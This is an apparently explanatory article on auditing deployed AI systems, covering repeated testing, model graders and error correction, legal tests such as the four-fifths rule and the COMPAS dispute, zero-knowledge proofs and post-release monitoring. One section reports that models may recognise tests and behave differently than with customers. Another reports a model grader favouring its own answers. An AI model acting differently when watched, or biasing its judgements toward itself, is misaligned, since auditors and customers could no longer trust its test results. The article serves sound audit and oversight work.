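| --- | --- | --- |
| One try at one question | 97.8 percent | 96.9 percent |
| Four tries at one question, all correct | 97.5 percent | 95.5 percent |
| Four tries at each of four variants, all correct | 92.4 percent | 85.8 percent |

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5 percent of questions correctly on all four tries. If its failures had been independent, that rate would have been about 91.5 percent, so nearly all its errors were on questions that it got wrong repeatedly. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would also fail variants of it. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a group of four variants, it failed just one of them 61 to 85 percent of the time. For models like these, an auditor will usually learn more by rewording a question than by repeating it word for word.

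These scores are not estimates of everyday error rates, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed and gave the models no search tool or other software. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, so the results matter more to an insurer whose customers send photographs of damage than to one that handles only text. People working without a calculator got 90.8 percent of the original questions right on a single attempt.

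Which measure matters depends on how the assistant is used. If customers ask a question once, the insurer can estimate how many answers will be wrong from the success rate on a single try. If the assistant processes claims in 20 steps and must get every step right, a 99 percent success rate per step means that it handles only about 82 percent of claims correctly, assuming failures are independent.

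Repeated runs cannot replace new questions. Suppose an auditor asks 75 questions four times each and gets 300 correct answers. If errors depend mainly on the question, those answers provide little more evidence than 75 would, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 4 percent instead of 1 percent. NIST used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show how statistical models can estimate the difficulty of each question and often measure uncertainty more precisely.

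### Who decides whether an answer is wrong?

Claims handlers could grade 2,000 answers in about 100 hours, at three minutes each. Handlers sometimes make mistakes or disagree, so two of them should independently grade part of the sample, with a rule for settling disagreements. A model can grade far more answers at little cost, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

The auditor needs to know any grader's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable answers it passes. The auditor can measure both by having experts grade some of the same answers. Checking only that the grader is consistent is not enough, because it can make the same mistake every time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore recommends comparing a model's verdicts with trusted labels.

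Model graders can be very accurate on narrow questions. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model checked whether reported software flaws matched known ones and agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50 reports. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether points made by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar, with 87 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity.

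Model graders do worse when grading requires more judgement. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, found that three model graders' scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. The human graders barely agreed with one another about how comprehensive the answers were, which may explain part of the weak correlation. The models agreed with one another much more than the people did, but they can share the same mistakes, so taking a vote among several models may add little.

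A grader that works on one kind of text may fail on another. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether models could replace a human grader of answers to German legal problems. GPT-5.4-mini, measured against one expert's grades, passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by models. The insurer should therefore check its grader on its own assistant's answers.

The choice of human raters also matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Both panels' combined ratings were reliable, so random carelessness does not explain the gap. A report that a grader "agrees with humans" is informative only if it identifies the humans. For the insurer,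 they should be people who know its policies and the law.

A model used as a grader may also favour its own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 did this so strongly that its ratings correlated slightly negatively with clinicians' ratings. Choosing a grader from a different developer than the assistant's model is an easy precaution.

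A grader that notices errors does little good if nobody acts on its findings. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the automatic check that could block a release flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, the model grader noted suspected bugs in 125. But it could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it filed almost all its notes about shopping carts and order confirmations under tone of voice.

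The notes could not have blocked a release, because the automatic check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, not to the grader's scores. The study covers a single product, and its result reflects how the company connected its software more than how well models grade. An auditor could have found the fault by planting a few known errors and seeing whether the check stopped them.

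### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the auditor knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, a standard formula can correct the error rate. The grader flags most of the wrong answers and a few of the acceptable ones:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

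Suppose a grader model flags 5 percent of an assistant's answers as wrong, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. The estimated true error rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or 2.6 percent. In a sample of 10,000 answers, about 260 are wrong, of which the grader flags 208 and misses 52. It also flags 292 of the 9,740 acceptable answers, so more than half of its 500 flags are false alarms.

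When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. The same 5 percent flag rate would imply no errors if specificity were 95 percent, but an error rate of 5.1 percent if it were 99 percent. Checking the grader on 100 acceptable answers would not measure specificity precisely enough to tell these cases apart. If it wrongly flagged three of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its specificity would run from about 91.5 to 99 percent.

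The formula can also produce impossible results. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy figures exceeded 100 percent, which the paper treats as a sign that the method had failed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small, which happens when the grader is little better than chance. The correction also assumes that the grader is as accurate on the test answers as on the answers used to check it.

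*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the grader. Suppose people check the insurer's grader on 100 wrong and 400 acceptable answers, and the results match the figures above. Even after the grader has graded 10,000 answers, the interval for the share of wrong answers runs from almost zero to 4.6 percent. If people instead graded 500 randomly chosen answers themselves and found 13 errors, the interval would be narrower, at about 1.5 to 4.4 percent.

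Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to improve on using the same human effort to grade answers directly. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Model graders help most when about half the answers are wrong, which is far from the insurer's situation.

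The insurer should therefore rely on people to estimate the error rate when it is low, and use a model mainly to find errors. In the example, staff would find 208 mistakes by reading the 500 flagged answers, compared with about 13 by reading 500 random ones.

### When the system recognises the test

AI models now often recognise that they are being tested. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that this raises the suspicion that models behave differently in tests and in ordinary use. Every calculation above assumes that the system responds to test questions as it would to customers' questions. If it does not, a 1 percent upper bound applies only to its behaviour in tests. Adding more cases will not help if the same clues reveal that they are tests.

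A model may behave well because the situation looks like a test. This is probably a minor problem for questions about the phone line's closing time, but it matters more when the auditor tests for misconduct, such as whether an assistant with access to claim records changes them without permission. The auditor can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may recognize a test without making such remarks.

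Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by using real customers' messages with the personal details changed, and by removing answer formats and file names that appear only in tests. They cannot be sure they have removed every clue. After release, the insurer can compare live answers with test answers to similar questions, which may also reveal drift.

### Release, restrict or refuse

Suppose claims handlers grade 2,000 randomly chosen answers and find 10 errors. The estimated error rate is 0.5 percent and the 95 percent upper bound is 0.85 percent, so the assistant meets the insurer's overall limit of 1 percent. The auditor must compare the upper bound with the limit, because with a much smaller sample, the true rate could easily be above 1 percent even if the estimate were 0.5 percent. An error rate of 0.85 percent would still mean about 1,700 wrong answers a month.

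The assistant makes three errors on the 300 additional deadline questions, a rate of 1 percent, which is ten times the limit for deadlines. Even a perfect score would not have been enough, since showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 questions answered without error. The insurer could refuse to release the assistant until the developer fixes the problem and the assistant passes a new, much larger test.

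It could also restrict the assistant by sending every deadline question to a member of staff. The auditor then has to test whether the assistant recognises these questions, including those that come up during a conversation about something else. Suppose the test shows that the assistant misses at most 3 percent of the 4,000 deadline questions a month, or 120. The upper bound on its error rate for deadlines is about 2.6 percent, so it would give about three wrong deadlines a month. That is 0.08 percent of deadline questions, just within the limit, unless the questions it fails to recognise are the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

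## How is a legal rule turned into a test?

To turn a legal rule into a test, an auditor identifies the duty and the outputs it governs, chooses a measurable proxy for the duty and sets a threshold. The auditor also has to record what the proxy leaves out. Most laws state the duty in words such as "misleading" or "discriminate" and don't specify how to measure it. Vadlamani and colleagues count the need for a quantifiable specification among the main obstacles to auditing AI, and suggest that each sector may need its own.

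### A coverage rule, step by step

In the insurer example, the law forbids insurers from misstating what a policy covers. The auditor first reads the rule to find out who owes the duty and whether intent or harm matters. If an innocent mistake breaks the rule even when the customer loses nothing, the auditor can count misstatements without asking why they happened or what the customer did next.

The auditor next identifies the answers that the rule governs. Suppose the assistant gives 200,000 answers a month, and in 60,000 of them it tells a customer whether the policy covers something. Some of those 60,000 answers are to questions about other subjects. When a customer asks how to upload photographs of a flooded basement, the assistant may say that the insurer will pay once the photographs arrive, which is a statement about cover. An auditor who searched only the customers' questions for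 the word "cover" would miss this answer.

The auditor could approximate "misstate" by failing any answer that contradicts the customer's own policy or omits an exclusion that would change what the customer ought to do. The current booklet is not a safe reference, because its terms may differ from the customer's. The insurer stopped covering flood damage to basements in March, but suppose that customers who renewed in January keep the old terms until the following January. An assistant that followed the updated booklet would wrongly tell these customers that they weren't covered for basement flooding, and a test based on the same booklet would pass the answer.

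Every misstatement breaks the rule, but no sample can show that the misstatement rate is zero, so the auditor needs a separate limit for the test. Showing that the rate is below 0.5 percent takes 598 coverage answers without an error. Even then, there could be almost 300 misstatements a month, and each would still be unlawful. The insurer should correct each one it finds and tell the customer. It might also set a stricter limit for wrongful denials than for wrongful promises, because a customer who is wrongly told that the policy excludes hail may never claim, in which case no complaint will reveal the error.

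This test would pass an answer that confirms cover for water damage but mentions the exclusion for slow leaks only at the end of a long paragraph. A court might call that answer misleading. The test also works only if the policy wording has one clear meaning. Courts often read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour, so an assistant could repeat the insurer's interpretation and still misstate the cover. The audit report should list these gaps, and a lawyer should read some of the answers that passed.

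### What one answer can show

An auditor can check some rules one output at a time. If the law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, the auditor looks for the disclosure in each conversation. If the law forbids the chatbot to reveal another customer's data, the auditor looks for names and claim numbers that don't belong to the person asking. Software can do much of this checking, but someone must first decide, for example, whether a line of grey text at the bottom of the window counts as a disclosure.

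Discrimination is often visible only across many outputs, so the auditor of a hiring tool needs the decision for every applicant, the group each applicant belongs to, and a statistic for comparing the groups.

Standards such as "reasonable" and "misleading" need legal judgement, though measurements can inform it. The insurer could show the answer about water damage to 200 customers and ask them whether the policy covers a slow leak. If 60 get it wrong, that is good evidence that the answer misleads people. But the law rarely specifies what share is too high, so a lawyer has to decide, and a court may disagree.

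### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical test for discrimination comes from hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted with three other federal bodies (EEOC, 1978). The auditor calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number of people selected by the number who applied, then divides that rate by the highest group's rate. The result is the impact ratio, which New York City's bias-audit law also uses. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate disadvantage.

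Suppose a small employer's hiring tool selects 48 of 120 men and 30 of 100 women. The rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can calculate a z-score, the difference between the rates divided by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 78 out of 220. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when z is above 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, only 5 percent of the time. For the small employer, z is about 1.5, so the gap is not significant.

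A large employer with 10,000 applicants in each group gets the opposite results.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men selected | 48 of 120 (40 percent) | 4,000 of 10,000 (40 percent) |
| Women selected | 30 of 100 (30 percent) | 3,600 of 10,000 (36 percent) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Result under the four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| z-score | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Statistically significant? | No | Yes |
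| 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio | 0.52 to 1.09 | 0.87 to 0.93 |

The large employer's tool passes the test, but it would have selected 400 more women if it had selected them at the same rate as men. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million times.

The impact ratio measures how large the gap is, and the z-score measures how hard that gap is to explain by chance. The ratio is unreliable when there are few applicants. With 120 men and 100 women, a tool that selects 40 percent of each group in the long run would still fail the four-fifths rule about 18 percent of the time. With enough applicants, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Selection rates of 40 and 39.5 percent would differ significantly with 100,000 people in each group. An auditor should report both measures, along with the confidence interval.

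The 1978 guidelines allowed for these problems. Agencies could find adverse impact at a ratio above 0.80 if the difference was significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and could disregard a ratio below 0.80 if the numbers were small and the difference was not significant. They could also look at a longer period or at the same procedure's results elsewhere. If an employer kept no records and employed fewer people from a group than expected from the labour market, the agencies could infer adverse impact from the missing data.

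The impact ratio measures a disparity but can't settle the rest of a legal claim. The claimant must also show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

Under the guidelines, agencies also usually examined individual parts of a hiring process only if the whole process had an adverse impact. A tool that screened out too many women might not be examined if later interviews favoured them. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for the tool's stage alone.

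### Does the four-fifths rule still apply?

The EEOC has abandoned the four-fifths rule, but employees and applicants can still sue over discrimination by effect, known in US law as disparate impact. As recently as 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* discussed how existing requirements under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, might apply to AI hiring tools. After President Trump's order of April 2025, the agency decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

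The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argued that they make employers liable for unequal results whether or not they likely intended to discriminate, and so push them to choose people by race. It also objected to the evidence employers needed to justify a test with an adverse impact, which included up to 34 "essential" items of documentation. In its view, selection tests are presumptively job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary practices can create liability.

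CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* explains that the opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts. The opinion also does not cover age discrimination, so it does not address the age claims against Workday.

The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The National Law Review reported that the agency had projected in its agenda that the change would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Liability for disparate impact remains because it is in Title VII, which the EEOC cannot amend.

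The 0.80 threshold was never binding law. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that Title VII lets it issue legislative rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Employers can still use the threshold as a warning sign, but the large employer in the example would be unwise to rely on its ratio of 0.90 if rejected applicants sued.

Evidence may become harder to find. The EEOC also voted on 8 December to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The applicants suing Workday obtained a court order for the company's workforce reports to the government, but future claimants may have no such reports to request. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that some state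 laws may still require employers to collect the data.

### Why COMPAS both passed and failed

The four-fifths rule compares how often a tool selects people from each group, regardless of whether its decisions are correct. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, was about how to compare its mistakes. ProPublica found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who faced no new charge within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did face a new charge, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as lower risk.

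The developer, Northpointe, replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that AVOIR, a fairness-auditing tool, validated both sides' claims.

An invented example shows how both can be true. A tool rates people as high risk, meaning a 60 percent chance of reoffending, or low risk, meaning 20 percent. These percentages are exactly right for two groups, A and B, but half of group A reoffends and only 30 percent of group B does.

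| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated high risk | 750 | 250 |
| Of these, reoffend | 450 (60 percent) | 150 (60 percent) |
| Rated low risk | 250 | 750 |
| Of these, reoffend | 50 (20 percent) | 150 (20 percent) |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 300 of 500 (60 percent) | 100 of 700 (14 percent) |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 50 of 500 (10 percent) | 150 of 300 (50 percent) |

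The tool is perfectly calibrated, but among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are over four times as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk rating.

This happens whenever the groups' base rates, the shares who reoffend, are different and the tool is imperfect. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of reoffenders that the tool rates high risk, and v the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct. In a group of N people, the tool correctly rates ptN people as high risk. These make up a share v of all high-risk ratings, so the number of false alarms is ptN(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives:

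false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

If v and t are the same in both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The only exceptions are a tool that raises no false alarms and one that never rates a reoffender as high risk. A developer could equalise the false positive rates by using a different cutoff for each group. But then a high-risk rating would be correct less often for one group, or the tool would miss a larger share of one group's reoffenders. Setting cutoffs by race may also be unlawful.

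The base rate uses new charges as a proxy for new crimes, which ProPublica could not count. If police charge one group more readily for the same conduct, that distorts both sides' measures.

### Who should choose the criterion?

Choosing between these measures means choosing who bears the tool's mistakes, and that choice can't be made using statistics. Equal false positive rates matter most to defendants who would not reoffend but may lose their liberty, while a judge needs calibration so that a score means the same thing for every defendant. When legal rights are at stake, a legislature or regulator should choose, because it can weigh these interests and be held accountable for the result. The federal agencies did this for hiring when they adopted the four-fifths rule.

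Where the law leaves the choice of measure open, the deployer should choose one before seeing any results, with legal advice and after consulting the people affected. The developer should not choose alone, because it could pick a measure that its product passes. The auditor should check that the chosen measure fits the law and publish the results for the main alternatives too.

Suppose the insurer's assistant sends customers from one ethnic group to the phone line twice as often as other customers. If that group asks more often about complicated claims, the gap might disappear when the auditor compares only customers with similar questions. The insurer may prefer that comparison, but a regulator might ask why the assistant handles complicated claims so badly, so the report should give both the overall gap and the gap among customers with similar questions.

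### Can a model judge legal compliance?

Models are most useful as graders when the legal question can be settled by checking facts. To check answers about contesting a refused claim, a model can extract the deadline from each answer, and ordinary software can compare it with the 60-day limit in the law. If the model misreads an answer, a person can see where it went wrong.

There is less reason to trust a model to decide what is misleading or unreasonable. Model graders had mixed results in the studies of human-rights cases and German legal problems. In both studies, the models graded the quality of legal answers, so neither study shows how often a model would miss an unlawful output.

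The insurer can measure that by having two lawyers independently grade the same answers the model grades, including some that break the law. If the lawyers agree on only 85 of 100 answers, the rule may be too vague for any grader to apply reliably. The insurer should then make the criterion more specific, or send answers like the disputed ones to a lawyer, before blaming the model for grading errors.

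### Proving compliance without revealing the system

A company may resist an audit that would expose its model or its customers' data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove to an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the paper's example, a financial institution has to show that its credit scores come from the model it declared.

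The institution first publishes digital fingerprints of the model and the approved input data. If anyone alters the model, its fingerprint changes. The institution then converts the model's calculation into a series of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for steps that do not fit this form. It uses these to generate a proof that the fingerprinted model produced a given score from an approved input. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters or the sensitive data.

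For a small credit model with about 7,800 parameters, generating a proof took 0.74 seconds and checking it took 0.15 seconds. The largest model tested, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, took about 8 seconds per proof. Large language models have billions of parameters, and full proofs are several orders of magnitude slower than running a model. The paper therefore recommends them for occasional audits. Methods that need less computation check only a sample of outputs or hide test inputs among real ones, but give weaker guarantees.

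A valid proof does not show that the institution uses the tested model for its customers. It could keep proving facts about the approved model while running another, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Ruling this out requires separate evidence from the live service, such as confirmation from secure hardware of which model is running. Converting the model for the proof can also introduce rounding errors of up to 0.1 percent, or 0.7 points on a credit score of 700, which could change the decision for an applicant at the cutoff. Any update to the model requires new proofs.

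These methods can also cover group comparisons. The paper describes a system by Toreini and colleagues that verifies whether selection rates or error rates are equal across groups without revealing the model or its data. Someone still has to decide which of those measures the law requires. Someone also has to decide what the law requires when an auditor can check a rule one answer at a time. The insurer could prove that every answer about contesting a refusal matched its booklet, but if the booklet were wrong, customers would still be told they had 30 days instead of 60.

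## How are outputs checked after release?

After release, a company should log what its AI system does, grade a sample of the outputs at regular intervals and investigate when errors exceed a limit set in advance. It should then correct or withdraw the system and test it again. Many companies do much less. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which only 9 percent of the tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

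### Why a release test expires

The insurer's assistant passed its release test with an estimated error rate of 0.5 percent. Suppose it gets 4 percent of questions about water damage wrong and 0.3 percent of all others, and that water damage accounts for 5 percent of questions. After a flood, water damage might account for 25 percent of questions. The overall error rate would then rise to 1.2 percent, above the insurer's limit of 1 percent, although nobody has changed the assistant. New users can also raise the error rate. If the insurer starts selling through a bank, the bank's customers may ask about mortgages and tenants, which the test questions barely covered.

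The facts or the assistant's instructions can also change. If the legislature extends the time to contest a refused claim from 60 to 90 days, a previously correct answer may become wrong. If an employee adds an instruction to keep replies under 50 words, the assistant might start leaving out exclusions.

The supplier may also replace the underlying model. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. The insurer's contract should require notice of each new version and let the insurer keep the old one until it has tested the replacement. The insurer can also run the same 200 questions every night. Because the questions stay the same, a large change in the results points to a change in the system, but this check won't reveal problems with new kinds of questions.

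Drift is often harmless, as when customers start writing shorter messages that the assistant answers just as well. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should respond to a significant rise in errors and ignore benign changes. Dolin and colleagues propose separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for worse performance. A change in the inputs is still a useful early warning, because the insurer can see it before anyone has graded an answer.

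### The steps of a continuing audit

The audit starts with the log, which should record the same details for each answer as the release test did, plus anything the filter blocked. The insurer also needs to keep dated copies of the policy booklets so that graders can look up the wording in force on the day of each answer. Different companies often hold these records in separate systems, and Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging among the main practical obstacles.

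The insurer then draws two samples, a random one to estimate the error rate and a risk-weighted one that includes more answers on topics where mistakes are common or costly. Suppose graders find 12 errors in 300 answers about water damage (4 percent) and one error in 300 answers about everything else (0.33 percent). If water damage makes up 5 percent of the traffic, weighting each rate by its share of traffic gives an overall error rate of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.33, or about 0.5 percent.

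Some topics come up rarely enough that the insurer can check every answer about them. For example, the assistant is supposed to send every deadline question to staff but may miss about 120 a month. The insurer can search the log for answers that mention a number of days and read them all. The search must not rely on the software that sends these questions to staff, or it will miss the same ones.

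Claims handlers grade the samples the same way they did before release. Their standards can change over time, so the insurer should mix in some answers from earlier months and check whether they get the same grades. This matters even more when a model does the grading, because its supplier may update it. If an update makes the model stricter, errors could appear to rise even though the answers are no worse.

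Complaints and staff incident reports can reveal errors that the sample missed, but they can't provide an error rate. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a 2026 review of research on medical devices, lists underreporting, late signals and the lack of a denominator among the weaknesses of data collected after sale. A participant in NIST's workshops expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Complaints may also fall simply because customers have stopped using the assistant.

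The insurer needs to set alarm thresholds before it sees the results. One disclosure of another customer's claim should trigger an investigation, whatever the error rate. For ordinary mistakes, the threshold has to allow for chance variation. *SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, gives an example plan with quarterly reviews, under which the hospital has to validate the model again if the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10 percent or a measure of the model's accuracy falls below 0.72.

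When an alarm sounds, the investigator reruns the failed questions and changes one part of the system at a time. If last month's model gives the same wrong answer but an updated booklet fixes it, the booklet is probably the cause. The investigator then searches the log for every other answer that relied on the same passage of the booklet to find out how many customers the insurer has to contact.

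Errors usually have to be corrected quickly, and Vadlamani and colleagues point out that there is no time to retrain a whole model while customers are using it. The insurer can instead replace the booklet, send questions on the topic to staff or roll back to the previous version. Rolling back works if a new version caused the problem, but not if the law has changed, because the old version will also be wrong. If the insurer can't contain the errors, it should switch the assistant off. Someone on duty needs the authority to do this without waiting for a committee.

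Before the assistant resumes normal service, it has to pass the questions it failed, the original release questions and a new random sample. Testing only the failed questions could miss new errors in other answers. For example, a longer instruction about water damage might make answers about theft worse. EU law requires a version of this continuing check, called post-market monitoring, for high-risk AI systems.

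### How soon would a weekly sample reveal a problem?

Suppose the insurer later adds car insurance, which is harder, and accepts an error rate of 2 percent. Each week it grades 400 random answers, which takes about 20 hours. The 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.014

The margin of error is 1.4 percentage points, so a rise in the error rate from 2 to 3 percent is within the margin. The insurer expects 8 errors a week at a rate of 2 percent and 12 at 3 percent.

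If the insurer sets the alarm at 14 errors, the chance of a false alarm is 3 percent in a week when the error rate hasn't changed. But if the error rate rises to 3 percent, the alarm has only a 32 percent chance of sounding each week. There is a 22 percent chance that it stays silent for four weeks, during which the assistant gives about 1,800 more wrong answers than at the old rate. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing the rise within a week, the insurer would have to grade about 1,500 answers, which takes 75 hours.

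Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed and the insurer runs an independent test each month at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. With the weekly alarm set at 14 errors, the chance is 82 percent. Investigators waste time on false alarms and may start to ignore real ones.

The insurer could make each monthly test stricter by dividing the 5 percent by 12. But with 1,600 graded answers a month, its chance of detecting a rise to 3 percent would then fall from about 80 percent to about 50 percent.

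### Tests that allow repeated looks

A sequential test lets the insurer check the results as often as it likes while keeping the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen level. In a simple version, a score starts at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the score by 1.5, because a wrong answer is 1.5 times as likely at an error rate of 3 percent as at 2 percent. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. The test raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

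As long as the true error rate is 2 percent or less, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds no matter how many answers the insurer grades or how often it checks the score. If the true error rate is 3 percent from the start, the alarm sounds after about 1,400 answers on average, or three and a half weeks.

Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a more general test that doesn't require the insurer to guess how high the error rate will rise. It calculates an upper bound on the error rate before release. After each new batch of graded answers, it also calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since release. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so checking repeatedly doesn't raise the risk of a false alarm.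 The inputs may drift in any way during the test.

These tests can be slow to detect a problem that begins late. If the error rate is 2 percent for a year and then 3 percent, the average since release takes another year to reach 2.5 percent. The running score has the same weakness, because months of good results push it close to zero. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe repeatedly starting new tests and raising the alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. The insurer gives up the lifetime guarantee but can still control how often false alarms occur.

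| Alarm rule, with 400 graded answers a week | False alarms if the rate stays at 2 percent | Average time to notice a rise to 3 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 or more errors in a week | 82 percent chance of at least one in a year | About 3 weeks |
| One running score, alarm at 20 | At most a 5 percent chance, ever | About 3.5 weeks if the rise comes at the start, much longer if it comes later |
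| A new running score each week, alarm when any reaches 100 | On average, at least 100 weeks before one | At most about 6 weeks, whenever the rise comes |

For most companies, I would choose the last rule, because problems rarely start on the day of release.

### When the truth arrives late or never

A claims handler can grade an answer about cover immediately, but can grade an estimate of repair costs only when the bill arrives. Small repairs finish first, so the earliest bills give a misleading picture of all the estimates. The insurer should compare groups of estimates at the same age, such as March's after 90 days with June's after 90 days. Sequential tests can be used even when the correct answers arrive late and in batches.

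If correct answers are scarce, the insurer can combine a few human grades with many from a model:

estimated error rate = model's rate on the other answers + (people's rate − model's rate on the answers both graded)

Suppose a model flags 5 percent of 10,000 answers as wrong. On another 400 answers, people find that 2 percent are wrong and the model flags 4.5 percent. The estimated error rate is 5 + (2 − 4.5), or 2.5 percent. The correction removes the model's bias on average, but an inaccurate model still adds noise to the estimate.

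In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built this estimate into a sequential test. They monitored a small language model that answered questions, using one question with a known correct answer and 15 without at each step, and made the questions harder from step 200. The average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a test that used only the questions with known answers. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the best version raised it at about step 450. The gain is modest. The experiments generally allowed up to a 25 percent chance of a false alarm.

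Sometimes people can't find out whether an output was correct because they acted on it. Suppose the insurer uses another AI system to predict which customers' pipes will burst, and sends a plumber to each of those customers. If the plumber replaces a failing pipe, it doesn't burst, and the correct prediction looks like a false alarm.

Hospitals can misjudge AI that predicts illness when its alerts lead to preventive treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose accuracy never changed but whose alerts led to more of this treatment. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity was off by about 40 percent. A hospital that trusted these figures might abandon a model because its alerts had succeeded in prompting preventive treatment.

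One remedy is to withhold the output for some randomly chosen cases. This gives an unbiased comparison, but it could deprive patients of a useful warning. Withholding is easier to justify for pipes, if the insurer excludes the most dangerous cases from the random selection. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back. In simulations, their corrected figures were close to the true ones. But the method requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, and so far it works only for a single yes-or-no prediction per patient.

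### The Epic sepsis model

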